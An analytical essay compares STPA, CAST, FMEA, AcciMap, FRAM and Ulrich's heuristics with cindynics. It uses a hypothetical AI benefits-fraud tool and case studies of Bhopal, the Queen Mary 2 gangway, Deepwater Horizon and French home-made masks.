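A safety analysis can cover fairness. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025), a study of AI for shortlisting job applicants, lists loss of fairness as an example.

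The analyst then describes the states of the system that could lead to these losses:

- H-1: The agency withholds benefit from an entitled claimant [L-1, L-3].
- H-2: The agency pays a fraudulent claim [L-2].

H-1 is a hazard because its effects depend on the claimant's circumstances. Someone with savings may get through a month without benefit, while someone else faces eviction. Bias in the tool would be a possible cause of H-1, not a hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming causes this early, since an analyst who starts by suspecting model bias may never look at the payment system. They also suggest combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

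Inverting a hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, such as "the agency must not withhold benefit from an entitled claimant". If the agency does withhold it, a further constraint requires the agency to detect the mistake and restore payment within a set time.

The analyst next draws the **control structure**, a diagram of who controls what, with commands going down and feedback going up. The table lists the main parts of the diagram for the benefits tool.

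| Controller | Controls | Commands sent down | Feedback sent up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency managers | Investigators | Number of checks; rule for suspending payment | Checks completed; money recovered |
| AI tool | Order of the investigators' work | Ranked list of claims | Results of past checks |
| Investigator | Payments | Suspend; resume | Claimant's documents; payment status |

The table shows that the managers decide when investigators should suspend a payment but get no count of the entitled people who lose money as a result. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure can expose flaws like this before the formal analysis begins.

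Analysts could disagree about whether the ranked list is a command. It effectively is one if investigators must work from the top, but it is only information if they may choose their own cases. An analyst who classifies it wrongly will usually find the same problems, because STPA covers bad commands in one step and bad information in the next.

**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could create a hazard. For "suspend payment", these might be:

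| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Investigator does not suspend payment when the claim is fraudulent | H-2 |
| Given | Investigator suspends payment when the claimant is entitled | H-1 |
| Mistimed | Investigator suspends payment before an entitled claimant's 14 days are up | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | Investigator keeps the suspension in place after documents have confirmed the claim | H-1 |

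Each entry names the controller, the command, the type of problem, the circumstances that make the command unsafe, and the hazard. The circumstances must be the actual ones, not what the investigator believes. For example, "when the claimant is entitled" is correct, but "when the investigator wrongly suspects fraud" is a cause and belongs in the next step.

According to the handbook, the four types provably cover every way a command can go wrong. Analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which a command would go wrong, and they may miss some, such as a claimant being in hospital and unable to open her post.

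**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe control action might occur. The handbook groups the causes into physical failures, flawed procedures or decision rules (the "control algorithm"), unsafe commands from another controller, and mistaken beliefs about the situation (a flawed "process model"). The analyst then traces each mistaken belief to feedback that was wrong, late, missing or misunderstood.

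In one scenario, the entitled claimant works shifts, so her income changes every month, and she reports each change as the rules require. Many past fraud cases also involved frequent changes, so the tool gives her claim a score of 94 out of 100. The investigator sees the score but not the reason for it, and takes it to mean that fraud is almost certain. Nobody has told him that three-quarters of the claims on the list are honest. The agency's procedure is to suspend payment before asking for documents, so he does so, and she misses her rent.

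A sound command can also fail to take effect. The investigator lifts the suspension after reading her documents, but the payment system releases money only at the end of the month.

The handbook warns against replacing scenarios with a list of separate causes such as "high score" and "bad procedure", because the harm may come from their combination. Writing good scenarios is difficult, and new practitioners get stuck at this step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal way to write them, partly to help these practitioners and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

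The analyst uses the scenarios to write safety constraints that the agency can put into practice. One is that *an investigator must not suspend payment without evidence of fraud other than the tool's score*. This is more useful than "never suspend payment to an entitled claimant", because the investigator does not yet know who is entitled. The analyst can trace the constraint back through the scenario and the unsafe control action to H-1, and from there to the loss of rent money. The delay in the payment system needs its own constraint, such as a deadline of one working day for releasing the money.

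The evidence rule makes H-2 more likely, because the agency will keep paying some fraudulent claims for longer. Suppose each claim is worth £600 a month and the rule delays every suspension by a month. The agency would pay an extra $120 \times £600 = £72{,}000$ to fraudulent claimants, while honest claimants would receive $380 \times £600 = £228{,}000$ that it would otherwise have withheld that month. This calculation is not part of STPA, which considers the worst case without estimating how often it happens. STPA can show that there is a trade-off, but the agency needs other evidence to decide how to make it.

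### CAST after an accident

In CAST, the analyst starts with a loss that has already happened and looks for the control failures that allowed it. Red Hat, a software company that recommends the method for investigating service outages, lists five steps: assemble the basic information, model the control structure, analyse each component's part in the loss, identify flaws in the structure as a whole, and create an improvement programme.

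MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies this to the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, using an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but the crew took off from runway 26, which was too short for the aircraft, when they should have used runway 22.

The pilots had an unrelated conversation for 40 seconds when the rules required them to concentrate, and they did not check the runway's heading against their compass. A CAST analyst assumes that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, and asks why each decision made sense to the person who made it. The pilots' chart did not show the route to the runway correctly because construction work had changed it. The airline had received a local notice by fax but left it out of the crew's flight papers because it relied on the airport's recorded broadcast to pass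 on such notices, and the broadcast did not include all of them. Comair was also in bankruptcy and wanted large wage concessions from its pilots, which Nelson gives as the reason for the conversation in the cockpit.

The analysis also covers organisations far from the runway. The controller on duty was handling both tower and radar. Federal managers had said two people should do this work, but never put it in the official staffing policy. They believed their spoken guidance was clear, while the local facility thought it was only a preference. In cindynics this would be a dissonance over a rule, and Nelson found it without using the term. But he recorded the two beliefs under separate organisations, so readers must combine them to see the conflict.

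CAST covers goals and rules more directly than basic STPA. According to the course material, analysts should look for conflicts between goals, such as safety and efficiency, and for unwritten rules. If a wrongful suspension led to an eviction, a CAST analyst would ask what the investigator on the case was trying to achieve that day. The investigator might say that his team had a target for closing cases and that everyone knew suspending first was quicker.

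People are more likely to give an answer like that if they trust whoever is asking. Palyok (2024), who manages safety systems engineering at American Airlines, describes visits where analysts compare the manuals with what workers actually do and draw the control structure with those workers. He considers partnership with the union essential.

Investigators can still miss an explanation because they never suspected it. *A Framework to Train Future Investigators* (2026) addresses this by adding STPA's four types of unsafe control action to CAST. The investigator lists every command available to each controller, treats each command as potentially unsafe, and drops it only if the evidence clearly rules it out.

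The benefits of CAST may depend on the team. For *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (2021), Thomas, Birla and colleagues taught the method to staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who then used it to analyse two real events. Groups of about four or more people got the most consistent results. The participants noted that most of their findings were missing from the official investigations. However, a facilitator reviewed every step of their work, and Thomas helped write the STPA manual, so their account is weak evidence that other teams would do as well alone. For AI, Carnegie Mellon University's *Applications of CAST to AI Incidents* (2025) suggests using the method to learn from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on past harms.

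### Where differences between actors enter the analysis

Both methods therefore already cover much of what a cindynic analyst looks for. The table compares them with the five dimensions of the cindynic grid.

| Dimension | Where STPA or CAST covers it | What an analyst could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The feedback each controller gets | What people outside the control structure know |
| Models | Each controller's process model | Contradictory beliefs of actors who do not control each other |
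| Goals | Stakeholders' goals in STPA's first step; conflicts between goals in CAST | A controller's private goals, which STPA's standard list of causes does not mention |
| Rules | Procedures and responsibilities in STPA; unwritten rules in CAST | Rules of organisations outside the system boundary |
| Values | Stakeholders' values, restated as losses | Who holds each value, and what they would refuse to do |

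STPA is good at finding conflicts between controllers. Suppose the agency also has a hardship officer who can order emergency payments, but an investigator's suspension blocks those too. Both officials control the same payments, so the conflict is visible in the control structure. Each may also assume that the other is looking after the claimant, a problem the handbook associates with this arrangement. *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson's book on STAMP, has a section on coordination among controllers. A cindynic analyst would probably find the same conflict but have no obvious reason to find it sooner.

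STPA also allows for people who don't follow orders. Leveson and Thomas say that a person may have good reasons to disregard a command, and that analysts should study what happens then. An STPA of the Nevada hospital could therefore have included a nurse who refuses to give fluids. But the refusal would probably have appeared as a command that nobody carried out, without prompting the analyst to ask what the nurse was unwilling to do and why.

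The analyst asks stakeholders about their goals in the first step of STPA, but can easily overlook goals in the last step, because the standard causes of an unsafe control action are failures, procedures, commands and beliefs. An investigator who suspends payments because he wants a promotion does not fit neatly under any of these. A beginner might leave him out, though an experienced analyst would probably include him, perhaps under decision rules or pressure from managers.

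For studies of whole organisations, the handbook adds interviews about culture, which it defines as a group's shared values and assumptions. The analyst promises anonymity, gathers complaints and turns them into principles for the leaders and engineers to agree on. These interviews could reveal much that the basic method misses. But because the aim is a shared culture, a group with good reasons to disagree could look like an obstacle.

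The list of losses depends on who helps to write it. The handbook allows management, regulations or customers to define it, and none of the four steps involves checking whether a claimant took part.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to AI agents that write code inside an AI company and defined the losses from the company's point of view. They acknowledge that this seems to understate the stakes, since society would bear some of the worst outcomes, but they kept society's losses separate so that the analysis would not become too diffuse. That is a sensible way to keep the work manageable, but it also means that a competent team can follow the method and leave out most of the people who could be harmed.

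STPA is least useful for finding mismatches between two actors who have no control link. Suppose a charity advises benefit claimants to report every change in their hours immediately, so that nobody can accuse them of hiding income. The fraud tool's vendor trained it on past cases in which frequent changes were a sign of fraud, so the charity's advice raises the fraud scores of the people it is trying to protect. The control structure has no arrow between the charity and the vendor, because they don't know of each other and exchange no commands or feedback.

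An STPA analyst could still find this by asking why an honest claim might get a high score. The handbook's diagrams also allow for communication between controllers on the same level, but the charity and the vendor do not communicate. The charity is easy to overlook because the handbook suggests drawing the system boundary around the parts the designers have some control over, and they have none over a charity. A cindynic analyst who included both would have to compare what each believes about frequent changes, but would first have to think of the charity.

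The handbook describes a real case of this kind from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. On the ferries, the cars were moving with their engines off, so the device disabled them and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. Leveson uses the case to show that a system can go wrong without any component failing. It also shows how hard it is to choose which actors to include, because someone drawing a control structure for an anti-theft device would have little reason to put a ferry operator in it.

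### Failure modes, AcciMap and FRAM

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts with the parts of a system. *Learning lessons from chemical incidents* traces it to the US Department of Defense in 1949. Analysts list the components, the ways each could fail, and the effects of each failure. In a common version they rate severity ($S$), frequency of occurrence ($O$) and difficulty of detection ($D$) from 1 to 10, and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number:

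$$\mathrm{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

For the benefits tool, one entry might be that the tax office's file of earnings arrives late, so the tool scores claims on old incomes. Multiplying ratings of 7, 4 and 6 gives a priority of 168. This number helps put repairs in a rough order, but a problem that scores 168 isn't necessarily twice as serious as one that scores 84, because the ratings are only ranks.

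FMEA would probably miss the shift worker, since every component worked as intended. A presentation from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, distinguishes systems that are unreliable but safe from those that are reliable but unsafe. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use FMEA for the same reason. FMEA is still useful for a deployment with a complicated data supply. A late tax file could harm hundreds of claimants, and an STPA analyst who treats "the tool" as a single box might never reach that level of detail.

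AcciMap, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1990s, is mainly a way to explain past accidents. The analyst draws a chart with government at the top, then regulators, company management, operational managers, the people doing the work, and finally the equipment and surroundings. Arrows show how decisions and events on one level contributed to those on another.

After an eviction, an AcciMap of the benefits deployment might link a government savings target to the agency's decision to buy the tool, then to the suspension rule and the missed rent. The analyst would ask which higher-level decisions made the suspension likely. Arrows don't have to represent commands, so the chart could include the charity's advice if the investigation uncovered it. But AcciMap has no standard list of causes to remind an analyst what to look for.

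The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). The analyst divides the work into functions, such as scoring claims, reading documents and answering the telephone, and records each function's input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The analyst then works out how each function varies on an ordinary day, and whether several small variations could combine into something dangerous.

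In the benefits agency, a FRAM analyst would ask what happens when the office is busy. At the end of the month, investigators may rely more on the score because they have less time to read documents. More claimants then phone to complain, which takes up time the investigators need for reading documents. Each change is small and understandable, and no one has broken a rule or given an obviously unsafe command, but together the changes can leave honest people without money for weeks.

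Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM alongside STPA to cover this kind of gradual change, and concluded that routine variation can slowly weaken safeguards that are adequate on paper. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, disputes the thinking behind FRAM, Hollnagel's wider theory of safety. Carlucci and colleagues also point out that STPA and FRAM both depend on judgement, so different analysts would plausibly get different results from the same material. The same is likely true of cindynics.

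### Ulrich's questions about whose interests count

Critical systems heuristics, a method from outside safety engineering, may be the closest alternative to cindynics. The Swiss scholar Werner Ulrich developed it in the 1980s as a set of 12 questions for examining a plan or an institution. He argued that every plan rests on judgements about what and whom to take into account, and that experts have no special authority to make those judgements for everyone else.

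The questions fall into four groups:

- **Motivation:** Whose interests does the system serve? What is its purpose? What counts as an improvement?
- **Power:** Who makes the decisions? Which resources do they control? Which conditions are outside their control?
- **Knowledge:** Who counts as an expert? What expertise does the system rely on? What is supposed to guarantee that it works?
- **Legitimacy:** Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? How can those people challenge the system? Whose view of the world does it reflect?

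Each question asks both how things are and how they ought to be. For the benefits tool, success may now mean money recovered from fraud, but a claimant might answer that it ought to include the number of entitled people paid on time. The vendor's data scientists and the investigators may now be the only experts, although a welfare adviser could have told them why shift workers report so many changes. There may also be nobody who speaks for the claimants.

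The difference between the two answers resembles a deficit in cindynics. In Ulrich's approach, though, the benchmark is an answer to an explicit question, and anyone affected can dispute it. This is an advantage over cindynics, where the benchmark may simply be the sponsor's. Ulrich's questions also bring in people with no control link to the system, such as the charity's clients, and cover goals and values that STPA's later steps can lose.

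The questions are less useful for finding out how harm would happen. By asking "Who speaks for the claimants?", an auditor may learn that nobody does, but will not learn that the payment system holds back money until the end of the month. Ulrich did not design the questions to compare what each pair of actors knows or believes, so the auditor could miss the contradiction between the charity and the vendor even if both answered fully. An auditor could still ask the questions first and use the answers to decide whose losses belong in an STPA or which actors need a cindynic grid.

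## What analyses of past accidents show

In theory, cindynics overlaps a good deal with the systems-safety methods, so it matters what cindynic analysts have found in practice. The 2022 ISTE book presents a working group's studies of three industrial accidents: the gas leak at Bhopal, the collapse of a gangway to the cruise liner Queen Mary 2, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. It also covers a project on home-made masks during the Covid-19 pandemic.

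Because the group knew how each accident ended, these studies may show that the grid exposes a conflict other analysts overlooked, but they hardly show that anyone would have noticed it a week before the accident.

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC) at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India. The plant used MIC, a volatile and highly toxic liquid, to make the insecticide Sevin. The water set off a reaction, and 43 tons of MIC vaporised and spread over the city. Eckerman and Børsen, in *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters*, report several thousand deaths and hundreds of thousands of permanent injuries.

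The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited. Union Carbide Corporation, an American company, controlled this subsidiary by owning 50.9% of its shares, according to Amnesty International (2014).

*Examples of Approaches*, the case-study chapter of the book's English edition, describes how the danger built up. The plant stood 5 km from the city centre. People who came from the countryside to work there settled right up to its gates, without any plan for the area. The plant never reached its capacity of 5,000 tons of pesticide a year, and by the early 1980s it was losing money because demand had fallen. Managers cut the workforce and replaced trained staff with less competent people. By December 1984, production had been stopped for a month and the remaining staff were doing maintenance.

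The group presented four earlier analyses of the disaster by other researchers alongside its own. *Bhopal Study*, an appendix to the English edition, describes Jeanne and Roger Kasperson's analysis as causal and linear, meaning that each event leads to the next. Grenouillet and colleagues drew a tree of causes, in which an analyst works back from the accident to all the conditions it needed. Pauchant and Mitroff took a systemic approach, and Le Coze and colleagues took one based on "filters".

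A linear account of Bhopal might run from the water to the reaction, the gas cloud and the deaths. A tree of causes would add conditions that had to be present at the same time, such as a large stock of MIC and homes close to the fence. Neither has an obvious place for what the managers believed when they cut the staff, or whether the staff agreed with them. Pauchant and Mitroff's analysis is probably the closest rival to cindynics, because Guarnieri compared Mitroff's layered model of organisational culture to the cindynic grid. It is therefore the analysis over which cindynics most needs to show an advantage.

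The group first described the situation at the plant and looked for the ten systemic deficits. It then compared the grids of the employees and the Indian subsidiary for 1980 to 1984. Finally, it followed Union Carbide over time and proposed actions. In his preface to the ISTE book, André Lannoy, vice-president of the institute that hosted the group, names a belief in infallibility and a failure to learn from experience as two of the main deficits.

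The table below is an illustrative comparison of these two actors, not the group's own grid. The losses, the staff cuts and the homes at the gates come from the chapter, but the beliefs and motives are hypothetical.

| Dimension | Subsidiary's managers | Plant employees | Possible route to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What each job costs | Which equipment is out of order | Managers cut a job without knowing what it prevents |
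| Models | A plant that produces nothing needs few people | A full tank is dangerous even when production has stopped | Too few trained people are there when a reaction starts |
| Goals | Stop the losses | Keep their jobs | Employees stay quiet about a danger |
| Rules | Carry out the savings plan | Follow safety procedures written for a larger staff | Employees skip steps they have no time for |
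| Values | Keep the plant open | Never endanger the families at the gates | Managers and employees disagree about when to stop work |

A tree of causes might list "fewer trained staff" among many conditions, and the natural remedy would be to hire more. The grid gives the analyst a reason to ask why the managers thought the staff cuts were safe and whether the employees knew better. If the employees did, the plant also needed a way for them to challenge a cut before it took effect.

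But cindynics has the least advantage over CAST when the pair being compared is the employees and their managers. Managers control employees, so the link between them would appear in any control structure, and a CAST analyst would ask why the cuts made sense to the people who ordered them. The group may also have missed a difference by treating the employees as one actor, because the trained workers who left and the less competent ones who replaced them probably had different ideas of how dangerous MIC was.

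Some of the most serious differences at Bhopal involved other actors. According to *More Information About Bhopal*, another appendix, Union Carbide knew that inhaling MIC could kill people and had many safety procedures for it. But the company did not disclose a study which found that heated MIC produces hydrogen cyanide and that injected sodium thiosulfate is an effective antidote. If the study was right, the company had information that Bhopal's doctors needed on the night of the leak. This dissonance over data could lead fairly directly to a loss, and there was no control link between the company and the doctors. An analyst could find it with the cindynic grid, but only by including the doctors, who are in neither of the two grids that the group compared.

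The same appendix reports that Union Carbide, the parent company, presented its MIC plant in the United States as a model of safety, under the motto "safety first". Yet the US Environmental Protection Agency found 67 MIC leaks there between January 1980 and the end of 1984, about one every four weeks. This fits the deficit of infallibility well, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how large the leaks were or how many a similar plant would have. It also covers the weeks after the disaster, so nobody in Bhopal could have known the full count beforehand.

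The choice of period also affects the findings. The chapter dates the plant to the end of the 1970s. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014) says Union Carbide set it up in 1969 and ten years later added two units to make the raw materials for Sevin on site instead of bringing them in by lorry or rail. On the ministry's dates, Union Carbide decided to make MIC beside a growing city just before the four years the two grids cover. An analyst who looked only at those years could take the stock of MIC as given and concentrate on how well people managed it. The group's longer history of Union Carbide gave it a chance to correct for this.

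Greater Bhopal grew from 225,000 people in 1961 to about 700,000 in 1980. The claim that the plant drew people to the city cannot explain all of this growth, because even on the ministry's dates, the plant did not exist for the first eight of those years.

Lannoy also noticed that the Bhopal study does not mention models of how toxic gas disperses, which engineers use to estimate how far a cloud will travel and how concentrated it will be when it arrives. Because there were homes right up to the gates, it was important to know whether anyone had such an estimate and who had seen it. This question fits under the grid's "models" dimension, but the heading alone doesn't show an analyst which models to include, and a chemical engineer would probably have thought of dispersion sooner than a specialist in organisations.

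Bhopal is also a poor test of the ten systemic deficits, even if they fit it well. Planchette notes that cindynics drew its concepts partly from Bhopal, so an analysis of the accident is almost certain to find the deficits that the accident helped put on the list. The gangway collapse and the Deepwater Horizon explosion are better tests in this respect, because both happened after Kervern had published the theory.

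### The Queen Mary 2 gangway

On Saturday 15 November 2003, the Queen Mary 2 was five weeks from delivery at a shipyard in Saint-Nazaire, on the west coast of France. At about 2.15 pm a gangway between the quay and the ship collapsed with 46 people on it. They fell 18 metres. Sixteen died and 30 were injured, according to *Collection of Information on the Queen Mary II Gangway Accident*, an appendix to the English edition. (MarineLink's *QM2 Accident Claims 15 Lives* (2003), which appeared two days after the accident, gave 15 deaths and at least 32 injuries.)

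The people on the gangway had come for different reasons. Two groups were visitors accompanied by shipyard executives. By tradition, managers, supervisors and some subcontractors' staff could show their relatives an unfinished ship in the evening or at the weekend. The third group worked for a cleaning company and was going aboard with a shipyard manager to dust electrical cabinets. The yard expected 1,019 visitors that afternoon, 796 of them between 2 pm and 3.30 pm, or about nine a minute if they arrived evenly.

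The working group had both a tree of causes and a cindynic analysis for this accident, so it could compare an engineer's explanation with one based on actors. It described the situation, looked for systemic deficits, filled in the grids and finally listed deficits and dissonances.

The record suggests where a grid could help. Forty-six people at 75 kg each weigh about 3.5 tonnes in total. The French firm Endel built the gangway, according to MarineLink, while the shipyard organised the visits. An analyst comparing the two would ask what load the builder expected, how many visitors the shipyard expected at once, and whether either had told the other. If the builder expected a few workers at a time and the shipyard expected a crowd, that would be a dissonance over data that neither could see alone. The attendance figures cannot establish whether this dissonance existed.

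The tradition of family visits counts as a rule, although it may never have been written down. Presumably it continued because people enjoyed it and nothing had gone wrong. The manager accompanying the visitors made checks at two points on the way, but if these were checks of who was boarding, they would not have limited the number of people on the gangway.

Most of this analysis may be unnecessary if the gangway was simply too weak for ordinary use. In that case, anyone crossing it was in danger, and an engineer could have found the fault by checking its strength. The grid would still be useful for explaining why nobody made that check, but the check itself would have been a quicker way to prevent the collapse.

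### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010 while drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico for the oil company BP. Eleven people died and 16 were injured. The rig sank two days later, and oil and gas flowed into the sea for 87 days, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *DWH Macondo*.

For this case the working group relied on other people's accounts. *Collection of Information on the Deepwater Horizon Oil Rig Accident*, another appendix, lists the final report of a study group of 40 experts independent of the companies, two French books, an article about BP and the 2016 feature film *Deepwater Horizon*. The expert report is a strong source, but the film is a strange choice for an analysis of what people knew and wanted, since a screenwriter can give a character motives the real person never had.

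The appendix takes a series of warnings from the expert report. In February 2009, an application to the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that regulated offshore drilling, described a spill from a blowout (an uncontrolled release of oil or gas from a well) as unlikely. A year later, somebody noticed a leak in the blowout preventer, the stack of valves that should seal the well in an emergency. In March 2010, fluids from the surrounding rock flowed into the well, and the crew had to drill around the affected section. In early April, the well lost drilling fluid into the rock until the crew pumped in a thicker fluid.

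According to Lannoy, the main risk factors in the ISTE study were pressure to produce and a failure to understand the physics of what was happening. The first is on the list of ten systemic deficits, as putting production ahead of safety, and the second is close to "knowing too little about the risks". These findings are plausible, but an experienced investigator would probably suspect time pressure on an oil rig without a new method.

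The five dimensions might add more if an analyst used them to follow one belief over time. The belief that a blowout is unlikely belongs under models, and the leak, the inflow and the lost fluid belong under data. After each event, the analyst could ask who knew about it, who still believed the 2009 estimate and whether anyone had told the regulator. The crew could have stopped believing the estimate while people on shore still relied on it.

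The group did not carry its comparison that far, judging by how it arranged the study. It listed the deficits of one actor, the representative of the company that had ordered the well, and added general remarks on how the actors behaved. It did not list dissonances separately, although it did so for the Queen Mary 2. Deepwater Horizon is therefore weak evidence for the comparison between actors, which is the most distinctive part of cindynics. Because the facts came from investigators who had used other methods, the group could reinterpret their findings but was unlikely to discover anything they had missed.

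### Home-made masks

The mask project is more interesting as evidence because the analysts used cindynics before they had the answers. *Contribution à l'étude de l'efficacité et de l'entretien des masques de protection* (2021) describes how the French society for disaster medicine asked the Institut pour la maîtrise des risques to lead the project. Hansen, Planchette and their colleagues, who wrote the paper, belonged to these two bodies.

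France required people to wear masks in public, and many poorer families sewed their own. Companies that sold fabric masks had to meet strict rules on the material, but no such rules applied to homemade masks. Video tutorials offered many designs with no assurance that they worked. Hansen and colleagues worried that people believed anything that looked like a mask would protect them like a real mask. In cindynic terms, the families had a mistaken model, little data and no rule to correct either problem.

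The team first used the five dimensions to look for gaps. It concluded that the project needed to examine the masks' shape, fabric, clogging, fit, washing, use and storage. It also decided to question the accepted model of how the virus spreads. The virus measures roughly 0.1 micrometres but mostly travels on much larger droplets and aerosol particles, so a test with the wrong particle size could be misleading.

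The question about the model turned out to matter. Two laboratories measured how well fabric masks filtered particles of two sizes, and compared their results with reference values from the French defence procurement agency:

| Particle size | Laboratory W | Laboratory X | Defence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 micrometres | 34% | 27% | 72% |
| 1 micrometre | 5% | 5% | 60% |

The French standard requires public masks in the less protective category to stop at least 70% of 3-micrometre particles. The agency's figure meets that threshold, but the laboratories' figures do not. The laboratories had adapted equipment built for other purposes and ran air through the fabric at different speeds. An analyst looking for a benchmark for "what a mask should do" would have found several, but no agreed way to measure any of them.

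The advice on washing is a good example of a dissonance, because the French medicines agency and the washing-machine manufacturers had different goals. The agency recommended a machine wash at 60°C for 30 minutes, but the project's textile group could not confirm that an ordinary machine does this. A "60°C" programme guarantees that the water reaches that temperature but not that it stays there, because manufacturers also want to sell machines that use little energy. A family following the advice would not know this. The difference seems to have been harmless, since the team could no longer detect viral particles after a wash on the 60°C programme, but results from a high-security laboratory that used the live virus were still awaiting permission for publication.

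It is less clear that cindynics deserves the credit. The textile group ran into the washing problem when it tried to check the temperature. Most of the other topics were already familiar to mask researchers, as the article's own history shows. A 1920 study had found that adding layers of gauze improved filtration but made breathing harder and caused leaks around the edges, and a 1987 study had identified fit as essential. In a 2013 experiment, 21 volunteers made masks from T-shirts, and surgical masks were three times as effective as the homemade ones at blocking the microbes the volunteers coughed out. A textile engineer and a microbiologist could have quickly drawn up much the same list without the grid. The grid may have added breadth by bringing fabric, washing machines and public beliefs into one project.

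Hansen and colleagues say that the project was far from finished. They had not measured how repeated washing affects a mask, and they wanted another €200,000 to answer the remaining questions. They also say that one purpose of the article was to persuade funders. That is a reason for caution about how much they credit to their approach, though it does not make the measurements wrong.

One doubtful assumption is their claim that everyone involved should share the same goals, values, data, rules and models. Shared data about filtration would certainly help, but a manufacturer and a health agency will still have different goals, and a solution that depends on their agreement may never arrive. Clearer washing instructions could help families without anyone having to change their goals.

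### Studies of organisations

Outside the book, the most relevant organisational study is Francoeur's (2019) doctoral thesis from Quebec, *Prévention et atténuation des crises à partir de l’attribution de sens*. It examines how a large urban public body deals with weak signals, the early and ambiguous signs that something is going wrong. The thesis uses cindynics, describing the organisation with the five-dimension grid and looking for systemic deficits among the things that stop people from acting on a warning.

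Francoeur studied six kinds of danger and ran a discussion group with two scenarios. Three show how the organisation normally picks up and passes on warnings: breaks in small water mains, leaks from natural gas pipes, and fires. In the other three, the handling of warnings went wrong: the break of a 42-inch water main, the puncture of a gas pocket, and a fire in the port that could have made ammonium nitrate explode.

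Francoeur used these cases to build a model in which a warning passes through three phases. Someone notices it and recognises it as a possible danger, others then amplify it, and the organisation acts. The process can fail at any phase. For example, a worker may see a wet patch above a large pipe and not recognise the danger, or report it to a manager who files the report and does nothing more, or persuade the manager but find that nobody has the authority to close the road.

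This is a better design than studying disasters alone, because it includes cases in which the organisation coped. If diluted responsibility appeared equally in both sets of cases, it would not explain why some warnings got through. But the cases also differ in how familiar they were to staff, who deal with small leaks and fires often enough to have a routine, whereas a 42-inch main rarely breaks. The organisation may have done worse in the unusual cases because they were unusual. With six cases, one organisation and one researcher, the study cannot separate the two explanations.

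Some studies that cite cindynics use little of it. *Risk Profiling from the European Statistics on Accidents at Work*, a study of construction sites, uses the five dimensions to organise information. It groups accident statistics with models to describe the risks, and uses rules and values to define what is acceptable and who is responsible. This may be a sensible way to arrange a risk assessment, but it does not involve asking a site manager and a scaffolder what each believes and comparing their answers. The study is evidence that other researchers find the categories convenient, but it provides little evidence on whether looking for dissonances prevents accidents.

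### Lannoy's criticism

In his preface to the ISTE book, Lannoy writes that cindynics works for accidents that have already happened. He considers the grid its main strength because it can reveal organisational sources of risk that other analyses may miss. In his view, the weak point is that once the analyst has filled in the matrices of deficits and dissonances, a decision-maker has to choose what to fix without figures for how likely each problem is to cause harm or how bad the harm would be. This could lead to too much spending or too little safety.

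In an invented example, a matrix contains two dissonances, and fixing either would cost £30,000 a year. The first has a 1% chance each year of causing a £2 million loss, so it costs £20,000 a year on average. The second has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a £500 million loss, an average of £50,000. For someone who cares only about average costs, only the second is worth fixing. If its probability were half as large, its average cost would fall to £25,000 and neither would be worth fixing. The matrix contains none of these numbers, so a manager could easily fix the wrong one because it came up more often in interviews.

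This criticism also applies to STPA. A made-up probability can be worse than none, because readers can mistake it for knowledge. For rare organisational failures, a rough ranking with reasons may be the most an analyst can honestly provide. Lannoy still seems right that cindynics should offer more help than it does, since picking out the five urgent cells from 75 is the hardest part of the work, and an analyst who only hands over the full set leaves that to someone else.

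Lannoy also doubts that analysis in advance will be as easy as analysis after an accident. An innovative product may have no regulations, little usable data and no validated models, which would leave three of the five dimensions nearly empty. The book is more confident, and Lannoy accepts that it is very probably right, but he wants better support for decisions first.

The mask project suggests that both could be right. Home-made masks had exactly the gaps that Lannoy describes. The analysts could still work in advance, but they mainly produced a list of open questions, and answering them took laboratories and money. An organisation analysing a new product should probably budget for answering such questions before it starts listing them.

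### Whether another analyst would find the same dangers

The people who carried out the book's case studies were trying to make cindynics accessible and show its value. They learned the method partly by working on Bhopal, and they also wrote the critique of the four earlier analyses. This doesn't mean they were unfair, but they knew which method they hoped would do well, and they had the older analyses in front of them when they made their own. A fairer comparison would give separate teams the same documents and number of days, with each team using one method.

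The group knew of some of these limits. In its midway survey, two of the ten members who replied said there were few real cases to use as a reference. Two wanted an outside organisation to supply a case to test whether cindynics can predict anything. The foreword to the ISTE book says the studies prove that the concepts can deal better with danger, but it admits that some of the studies were incomplete, and incomplete studies of known accidents cannot prove this.

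The foreword also does not describe a test of whether two analysts working separately would produce the same matrices. Members worked in subgroups and valued the exchange of views. Discussion may well have improved the results, but it hides how much members would have disagreed on their own. Agreement between analysts is a concern for other methods too. The US nuclear regulator's trial of CAST suggested that small groups get less consistent results.

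A test of agreement needs some care, because most cells in a dissonance matrix are harmless and two analysts will agree on many of them by luck. Researchers often correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa. If $p_o$ is the share of cells on which two analysts agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

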